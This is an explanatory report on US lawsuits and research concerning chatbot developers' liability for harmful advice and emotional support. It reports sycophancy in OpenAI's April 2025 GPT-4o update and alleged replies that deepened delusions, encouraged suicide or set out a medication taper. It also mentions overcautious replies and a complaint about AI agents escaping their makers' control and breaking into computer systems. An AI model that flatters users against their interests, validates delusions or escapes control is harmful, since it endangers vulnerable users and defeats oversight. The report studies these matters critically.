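# Legal and corporate responsibility of AI developers for chatbot advice and emotional support

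## What are chatbot companies being asked to answer for?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are general-purpose chatbots, which their makers offer for any task, from fixing a spreadsheet to explaining a rash. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, built its business on companion chatbots, characters with whom a user has a continuing social or emotional relationship. The two kinds overlap because many people confide in general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to turn to ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier.

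Since 2024, users and bereaved families in the United States have sued over such conversations, alleging that a chatbot's replies injured or killed someone. Most of them sue in tort, the branch of law that lets an injured person claim money for a civil wrong. They mainly sue the developer, the company that trains the model inside the chatbot. The company that offers the chatbot to the public is its deployer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are both developers and deployers. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court dockets for an app maker, found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by October 25, 2026. Almost every account of how a conversation led to harm is therefore still an allegation.

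### How a chatbot learns to please

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text until it can predict how a passage will continue. The resulting model is fluent but not yet very useful as an assistant. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal answers, some written by people and some by earlier models. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

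What a model learns depends on which replies score highest. OpenAI listed several reward signals: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The developer also decides how much each signal counts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid reply earns 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for popularity, while a flattering reply earns 5 and 9. If accuracy makes up 80 percent of the total and popularity the rest, the candid reply wins by 8.0 to 5.8. If accuracy makes up only 40 percent, the flattering reply wins by 7.4 to 6.0. Over many conversations, the second weighting moves the model toward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests.

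A chatbot can flatter users even if no engineer ever instructed it to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that developers do not know at a precise level why a model chooses certain words over others. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes Amodei and suggests that this may make the usual analysis of a defective design hard to apply. But people at the company did choose the training signals and how much weight to give each one. After training, they also write the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives with the user's messages. They decide what persona the chatbot presents, whether it remembers earlier conversations, and which safeguards it has, such as referrals to a crisis line, age checks or ending a conversation.

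### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI itself described the best-documented case of sycophancy in a commercial chatbot. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released an updated version over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. By April 27, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

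By OpenAI's account, the updated model not only flattered users excessively but also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

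OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company's required pre-release checks did not include a test for it. The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and user response and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

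OpenAI made this fairly detailed admission in blog posts, not in court. It is also the company's "early assessment" of its own mistake, which outsiders cannot easily check without access to the training data. The admission is useful to plaintiffs mainly because OpenAI concedes that it knew the general risk and could reverse the change within days once it decided to. It is much weaker evidence about any particular injury. The faulty version was in general use for only a few days, while many of the lawsuits concern conversations that ran for months, and some concern people who died long after the rollback. The plaintiffs in those cases have to show that the ordinary versions of ChatGPT were dangerous too.

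### What the plaintiffs allege

The most serious allegation is that a chatbot encouraged someone to die by suicide. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. Another suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that brings many of these cases, allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical exchanges that persuaded him life was suffering. They add that he had no history of mental illness, which matters because a defendant is likely to look for other causes.

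Other plaintiffs survived and allege that a chatbot deepened their delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers the suit of a California man with bipolar disorder, who says that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that its replies drove him further into them. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works make similar claims about months of conversation. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died. Tech Justice Law describes both as victims of "AI-induced psychosis", a lawyers' label that assumes AI was the cause, which is disputed.

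The complaint that chatbots foster dependence is less specific and concerns more of the product's design. Lawyers for seven plaintiffs make it in the petition that led to the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026), which joined a group of cases against OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI fostered psychological dependence through humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a memory that stored intimate details, a push to keep conversations going, and constant availability that could displace human relationships. Many users would find some of these features convenient.

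Dangerous advice is easier to identify than dependence. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. A lawyer can show a jury a schedule like that, but dependence builds up over months, and a plaintiff may struggle to find one message that looks wrong by itself.

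Some plaintiffs never confided in a chatbot but are suing over harm done by someone who used one. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors accuse OpenAI of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement" and of failing to alert the police, as Dupré reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). How far a company's duties extend is a harder question when a user harms other people.

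### Blame, company policy and liability

The Tumbler Ridge case also shows how loosely people use the word "responsible". *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had considered warning the police about the shooter's conversations months before the attack. Its leaders decided not to and closed the account, but the shooter opened another. Whether the leaders deserve blame is a question of moral responsibility, which depends on what they knew and could have done. People can form a view on that without a court ruling.

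Corporate responsibility means the obligations a company takes on through its own policies and promises, such as a rule about when staff call the police or a test that every model must pass before launch. Outsiders can seldom enforce these obligations directly, and the company can usually rewrite them. Legal responsibility, or liability, is narrower and exists only where a law entitles a claimant to a remedy and the claimant proves what that law requires. A person could think OpenAI's silence was shameful and still doubt that any law required it to speak.

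After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that "we have a responsibility to adjust accordingly", which accepted a corporate responsibility but conceded no legal claim. A company's public assurances can still break the law, because consumer protection law prohibits deceptive business practices. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and their primary charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

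### What each stage of a lawsuit proves

An American civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states the alleged facts and legal claims. Filing one proves only that someone has made the accusation. The chat logs quoted in a complaint may well be genuine, but the plaintiff's lawyers chose which parts to quote.

The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss (called a demurrer in California state courts), arguing that the law would provide no remedy even if every alleged fact were true. The judge therefore assumes that the facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. In May 2025, in the first substantive ruling in this field, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go forward without deciding whether the chatbot had caused a boy's death. A dismissal would have meant that the law offered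 no claim on the alleged facts, and would also have left open whether they were true.

If the suit survives, it moves to discovery, where each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This is often the most valuable stage for plaintiffs, because they usually can't get a chatbot company's test results and internal warnings any other way. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the important facts. Otherwise the case goes to trial, where the plaintiff must normally show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. A verdict binds only the parties to that case. Other judges may find a trial court's reasoning persuasive, but they are required to follow only the appeals courts above them. The lawyers who petitioned to join the ChatGPT cases pointed to a "paucity of appellate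 authority" on chatbots.

Most civil suits never reach a verdict, because the parties can settle at any point. The parties in Garcia's suit announced a settlement in principle in January 2026, and in October the plaintiffs dismissed the case "with prejudice", which bars them from bringing the same claims again. Moen notes that the terms are not on the public docket. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid discovery, publicity or the cost of a trial, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. A settlement is not a finding of fault, and it leaves the legal questions undecided for later cases.

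### The suits so far

Megan Garcia filed that case in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. Her lawyers describe it as the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company. It named Character Technologies, the company's two founders and Google, which had invested heavily in the business, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Other families followed, including three who sued Character Technologies and Google within two days in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

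In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. On November 6, seven more plaintiffs or families sued the company. Four of those suits concern people who died, and living users brought the other three. By then, AI companies faced 13 product liability suits, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025).

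The seven November plaintiffs asked the California courts to put their cases and Raine's before a single judge. Four newer suits were added before the hearing, and on February 3, 2026 the Superior Court of California coordinated all twelve as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, proceeding JCCP 5431. Five had begun in Los Angeles, five in San Francisco, and one each in San Diego and Alameda counties. The court found the cases complex and suitable for joint handling, and paused them until a coordination judge took over. It did not rule on fault. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raine family and First County Bank, the plaintiff in one of the newer suits, opposed it. The Raines had the oldest case and probably the most to lose from a delay.

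The group has grown quickly since. On October 14, 2026, Bernard and Hendrix counted four more private suits, including those of Habib, Hill and Works, which the lawyers expected to join it. On December 1, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. Focal News is a small local site, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Larger counts include cases outside this group. Dupré's early September count of more than 50 suits against OpenAI covers harm cases in any court, including 37 over Tumbler Ridge.

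Google faces claims over its own chatbot, Gemini, as well as over Character.AI. The family of Jonathan Gavalas alleges that Gemini played a part in his suicide, in a case that ChatGPT Is Eating the World described as possibly the first wrongful death suit about that product. *AI Chatbot Lawsuits*, from the plaintiffs' firm Morgan & Morgan, dates a Florida father's suit over a Gemini death, apparently the same case, to 2026. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple has since sued over Gemini on school-issued laptops, alleging that it led their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached a suicide plot. The November 2025 tracker also listed Meta and Microsoft, but only as defendants in defamation suits, which concern false statements about a person rather than harm to someone who confided in a chatbot.

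No suit of this kind over a conversation with Claude appears to have become public by early December 2026. The November 2025 tracker, now a year old, listed no product liability case against Anthropic. Anthropic and other companies received a warning letter from 42 state attorneys general. Anthropic is also a defendant, with Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The four advocacy groups behind that case object to AI agents that escape their makers' control and break into other people's computer systems, not to chatbot conversations.

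## How good is the evidence that chatbots harm people who confide in them?

A plaintiff who blames a chatbot for an injury has to prove both general and specific causation. General causation means that something can cause a certain kind of harm, as smoking can cause lung cancer. Specific causation means that it did cause that harm in the plaintiff's case. Research helps mainly with general causation, and it has to be about the kind of injury the plaintiff claims. For example, a finding that flattery makes people stubborn in a quarrel does not prove that it can make them suicidal.

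The evidence is strongest for the mildest harms. Experiments show fairly clearly that flattering replies change how people judge their own conduct. Results on loneliness are mixed. Research on psychosis and suicide includes many tests of what chatbots write and a growing number of reports on individual patients, but few studies that compare users with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

### Flattery and judgment

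*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The study used 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. On the ordinary requests, people endorsed the user's conduct 39 percent of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers chose Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of those cases, and they endorsed 47 percent of the harmful or dishonest acts. The study's headline figure is that models affirm users 49 percent more often than people do. This seems to be an average of gaps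 in percentage points, so the relative increase would be larger than 49 percent.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Those who got the sycophantic version were 25 percent more convinced that they were right. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to repair the relationship was 21 to 28 percent lower. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. Telling them that a reply came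 from a machine did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

Because Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the two versions at random, the difference in replies must have caused the difference in attitudes. But the experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from critical replies making people more contrite, rather than from flattery. The researchers also measured intentions right after a single conversation and did not track participants over the following weeks. The models they tested included GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. A court could reasonably accept the study as proof that sycophancy can distort an ordinary adult's judgment, but it would need much more evidence to find that sycophancy caused a delusion or a death.

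### Loneliness and dependence

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomized trial on the emotional effects of using a chatbot, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

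Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. But every participant used a chatbot, so these changes may have had another cause, such as a holiday or a change of season. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. However, the researchers randomized the voice and the topic, while participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a required minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

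The trial's randomized comparisons found small effects that point in different directions. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than people assigned open-ended ones. Voice users did a little better than text users, but this advantage faded with longer use. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user spent less than 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot for hours every night.

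An earlier set of experiments, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), did include a control group. People who talked to a companion chatbot reported significantly less loneliness than the control group on four of the seven days. Loneliness fell in the control group too, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. The experiments measured how people felt right after a conversation, which may be quite different from how they would feel after a year of such conversations.

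For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being. In the researchers' statistical model, less time spent with other people in person explained most of that pattern. The link was weak. Users one standard deviation above average in early engagement scored only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower in later well-being through continued use, and the researchers found no significant direct link between early use and later well-being. The follow-up survey measured current chatbot use, human contact and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first and turned to a chatbot afterward. The follow-up also missed 63 percent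 of the original group. The study is a reason to research companion chatbots further, but it falls well short of proving that they make people unhappy.

### What current models write to people in crisis

In other studies, researchers send a chatbot messages that a suicidal or delusional person might write, then grade the replies. These tests can show that a product gives dangerous replies, but they involve no human users, so they can't show how often such replies injure anyone.

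In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama respond to 30 questions about suicide (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). Clinicians had earlier ranked the questions by how risky it would be to answer them. The researchers asked each chatbot every question 100 times through its public website and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build products on the model, for a total of 30,000 replies. The chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions 4.6 percent of the time on the public sites and 24.8 percent of the time through the API. For questions one risk level lower, the rates were 48.4 and 80.1 percent. Not all direct answers were harmful, since they included advice to call a crisis line. Still, the gap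 suggests that much of the protection comes from safeguards added around the model, which a company that builds its own app on the API may not get.

Single questions are also an easy test, because people often hint at suicidal thoughts gradually. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges. A language model played troubled teenagers from 106 scenarios written by clinicians, and a second model graded the replies against 22 safety criteria. The tested models failed 43.3 percent of the applicable criteria. Adding instructions stating that the user was a teenager and that safety came first reduced failures to 24.9 percent.

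Those instructions helped much more with some problems than others. They cut failures on emotional dependence from 54 to 15 percent, but the models still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 percent of the time. Without the instructions, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal.

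Mock and colleagues scored strictly, counting a criterion as failed if the model failed it in any variant of a scenario. Their automated grader agreed only moderately with clinicians on the replies where a criterion applied. They also tested models through APIs, and the public apps may well do better, judging by Cantor and colleagues' results. These limitations are harder to use as an explanation for the differences between products. Without the added instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0 percent of the criteria and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 62.4 percent, so a failure rate much lower than Gemini's was clearly possible.

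OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 met the company's own standards in 91 percent of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the updated model's replies with GPT-4o's counted 52 percent fewer undesirable ones. They agreed with one another on what counted as undesirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even experts would dispute many individual replies. Refusing to answer is not always the safe choice either. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which only 4 percent of chatbot replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice, possibly because developers had made the chatbots too cautious.

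*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about delusions than tests with invented dialogue, because it uses real transcripts from eighteen people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had behaved badly. They gave newer models each stretch up to one of the user's messages and graded the next reply. In the original transcripts, 86.2 percent of the graded replies showed delusion-linked behavior, such as endorsing a false belief. The figure was 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 64.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

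The drop from 86.2 to 15.6 percent overstates the progress. The researchers had chosen the transcripts for their bad replies, so new replies from the same model were bound to look better on average. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, its rate was only 50.3 percent. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4's 15.6 percent with that figure, and the improvement is still large.

Moore and colleagues also found that adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. A model could therefore pass a short safety test but do badly in conversations that last months, like those at issue in the lawsuits.

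### Delusions in the clinic

Psychiatrists have begun to publish accounts of patients whose delusions developed alongside heavy chatbot use. In *You're Not Crazy*, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco described a woman with no history of psychosis who became delusional during immersive chatbot use. She recovered, then relapsed three months later, after returning to the chatbot. A relapse after renewed exposure to a suspected cause can be good evidence that it is responsible, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants, and either change could have brought the psychosis back.

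Other reports have similar complications. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months before she reached the hospital, but she also had a fever and a racing heart, and doctors investigated physical causes extensively. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose doctors attributed his manic episode to drugs. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, which could have worsened the episode without starting it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already in treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings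 with a chatbot.

Larger collections of cases show that these patients are not isolated. Danish researchers searching psychiatric notes identified 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidality or self-harm. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told *The New York Times* about their patients' experiences with chatbots, which were mostly negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). But clinicians mainly see people who are unwell, so their notes are unlikely to include people whom a chatbot calmed down or who used one for years without trouble.

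*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that this evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The main difficulty is the order of events, since sleeplessness, grand ideas and long nights of typing may all be early signs of an illness that was coming anyway. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist interviewed in *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, 2026), predicted that companies would defend themselves by calling heavy use a symptom. He compared the problem to the long dispute over cannabis and psychosis.

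### Evidence that chatbots help

The best-known trial of whether a chatbot can help people tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms had improved more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group after both four and eight weeks. Therabot users spent about six hours with the chatbot on average.

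Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users. That figure compares users before and after treatment, so it includes any improvement they would have had without Therabot. The trial's waiting list is also a weak comparison, because any friendly daily attention might produce better results than waiting. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, supervision that people confiding in an ordinary chatbot don't have.

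*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday use. The researchers assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. On a standard depression questionnaire, the ChatGPT group improved by 0.44 standard deviations more than the no-chatbot group, and the therapy chatbot group by 0.47, both moderate effects. Neither group did significantly better than the no-chatbot group on a second depression scale, anxiety or general well-being, and the therapy chatbot did not beat ChatGPT on any measure. The researchers excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment and treated the comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot as exploratory.

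Other 2026 results are broadly similar. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a randomized trial at several institutions, loneliness fell faster over a semester among people who used an app called Flourish than in the control group, and the users' positive moods and resilience improved. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found a reduction in depression of 0.40 standard deviations, but practically no effect on anxiety across eight studies.

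The evidence for these benefits is better controlled than most of the evidence of serious harm, but it does not rule that harm out, because a product can help most people a little and injure a few badly. Kuta and colleagues had no reports of safety incidents among the 104 people assigned to a chatbot. When no events are observed, a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about 3 divided by the number of people observed, here 3/104, or nearly 3 percent. A trial of that size could easily miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000, which would be tens of thousands of people among hundreds of millions of users.

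### How many users are in distress

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.07 percent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company did not give a user total with these estimates, but ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). At 800 million, the percentages come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. *AI in Psychotherapy*, a 2026 review, used about 900 million users, which raises the figures to 630,000 and 1.35 million.

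The groups in these figures overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Many of the same people probably appear week after week, so multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total. OpenAI also warns of false positives, which can make up a large share of the users flagged when a condition is rare. Suppose 0.10 percent of users are really at risk, and a detector catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 7 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.08 percent of users correctly and about 0.07 percent by mistake, for a total of 0.15 percent. Nearly half of the users it flagged would not be at risk, even though it classified almost everyone correctly.

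Even a perfect count would not show cause, because it would include people who were suicidal before they opened ChatGPT, people whom the conversation made worse and people whom it helped. The estimates do establish that OpenAI knew, by October 2025 at the latest, that a very large number of people in danger were talking to its product.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose that chatbots had no effect at all on suicide. Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide in a year. If a billion people use chatbots and die at that rate, the expected number of deaths is

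1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 a year,

or nearly 250 a day. Some of these people would have told a chatbot how they felt, just as some would have told a friend or written it in a diary. If only 1 in 100 had done so, families could find 900 such conversations a year, all in a world where chatbots were harmless.

Deaths among users, even hundreds of them, therefore cannot by themselves establish general causation. The same arithmetic does not show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised the suicide rate among a billion users by 5 percent, they would cause 4,500 extra deaths a year, spread over many countries and hard to distinguish from normal changes in national figures. If they lowered the rate by 5 percent, they would prevent 4,500 deaths a year, but nobody could identify the people saved, and court cases would not reflect them because families sue only over deaths that happened.

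The base rate also measures only deaths and doesn't describe what the chatbot wrote. A log in which a chatbot encourages someone to die is evidence of a dangerous reply, and may be strong evidence about that one person. To learn how much such replies raise the risk in general, researchers would also need logs from people who received similar replies and lived.

The figure of 90,000 is only a starting point because suicide rates differ so much between groups. A better estimate would multiply the number of users in each age group and country by that group's suicide rate, then add the results. Cantor and colleagues note that about 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, which is nearly 15 per 100,000. At that rate, there would be almost 150,000 suicides a year among a billion users. Young children lower the worldwide rate because they very rarely die by suicide, but few of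 them use chatbots, so leaving them out would raise the estimate. Teenagers use chatbots heavily and in most countries have lower suicide rates than adults, so a young user base would lower it.

The general population is the wrong comparison for people who confide in a chatbot about suicide, because they are already at higher risk. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 1 in 200 people with signs of suicidal planning die within a year whatever they do online. OpenAI's estimate implies 1.2 million such users in a single week, of whom 6,000 would then die within a year. A study that compared them with average users would find a large difference in deaths even if ChatGPT had harmed none of them.

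### What study would settle the matter

The textbook answer is a randomized trial in which some people get a chatbot and others do not. For suicide, such a trial would have to be enormous. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 9 to 10.8 deaths per 100,000 in a year, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

7.84 × (0.00009 + 0.000108) / (0.000018)² ≈ 4.8 million.

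Recruiting only people at high risk would shrink the trial, but no ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot they suspected was dangerous. It would also be nearly impossible to keep the control group off all chatbots for a year.

A randomized rollout of a safeguard is more practical. A developer with a new protection that it expects to help, such as better handling of long conversations, could choose at random which users receive it first. Independent researchers could then compare the two groups' emergency visits, psychiatric admissions and suicide attempts, using medical records that users had agreed to share. Those events are far more common than deaths, so the study could be smaller than one that counted deaths, and ChatGPT has more than enough users for it. Because of the random assignment, heavier use by sicker people could not explain the result. The trial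 would show whether the lack of that safeguard causes harm, but not whether people would be better off without chatbots.

That broader comparison, and the question of psychosis, would require a study that measures people's mental health before they begin heavy use and follows them alongside similar people who never do. Chat logs could help establish the order of events by showing whether a delusion appeared first in the user's messages or the chatbot's. UCSF psychiatrists are already studying such logs with Stanford researchers, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Logs from patients alone would have the same problem as the case reports, so the researchers would also need conversations from comparable users who stayed well. The developers hold most of those conversations and decide who gets which version of the product, so outsiders can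 hardly do this research without their cooperation.

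## Is a chatbot a product, and when is its design defective?

To hold a chatbot's developer liable, a plaintiff must prove that the chatbot injured someone and identify a legal rule that makes the company responsible. The most attractive rule for plaintiffs is strict product liability, which requires the maker or seller of a defective product to pay for the harm it causes even if nobody at the company was careless. The plaintiff still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show how a reasonable company would have behaved.

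Strict liability covers products, but a person injured by a service normally has to prove negligence, and a person misled by an idea often has no tort claim. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay in favor of extending strict liability, traces the distinction to Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court. In a 1944 case about an exploding soda bottle, Traynor argued that manufacturers can foresee and insure against dangers their customers cannot see. The court adopted strict liability in 1963. Services seemed different because the provider usually deals with the customer directly, which makes carelessness easier to prove.

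The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible property, but software and electricity can also count when companies distribute them in much the same way as tangible goods. Courts nevertheless spent decades treating software as a service and settling disputes under the user agreement, as the lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) note. OpenAI wants courts to keep doing so, and in its filings in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* it calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to the National Law Review.

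ChatGPT has features of both a product and a service. OpenAI supplies the same few models to hundreds of millions of people, and no employee exercises judgment over an individual reply, which resembles mass production. But ChatGPT also writes each reply for one person, as a tutor or counselor would.

### Mushrooms and flight charts

The leading case on harmful information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court decided under California law in 1991. Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The judges held that strict liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas printed in it. They feared that liability without fault would discourage people from publishing ideas. They also rejected the negligence claim, because the publisher had no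 duty to check the author's facts.

Courts had earlier applied strict liability to one kind of printed information, aeronautical charts. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a chart showed the approach to Las Vegas from above and from the side. The two drawings were the same size, although one covered 15 miles and the other only 3, so a pilot could misread the chart even if every number on it was correct. The *Winter* judges accepted this exception because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. They thought the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested in passing that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

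Some chatbot replies are much more like charts than others. The woman with epilepsy whose parents sued OpenAI allegedly got a schedule from its chatbot for reducing her medication. Someone who asks for doses and dates wants a tool that works, and has little interest in the chatbot's opinions.

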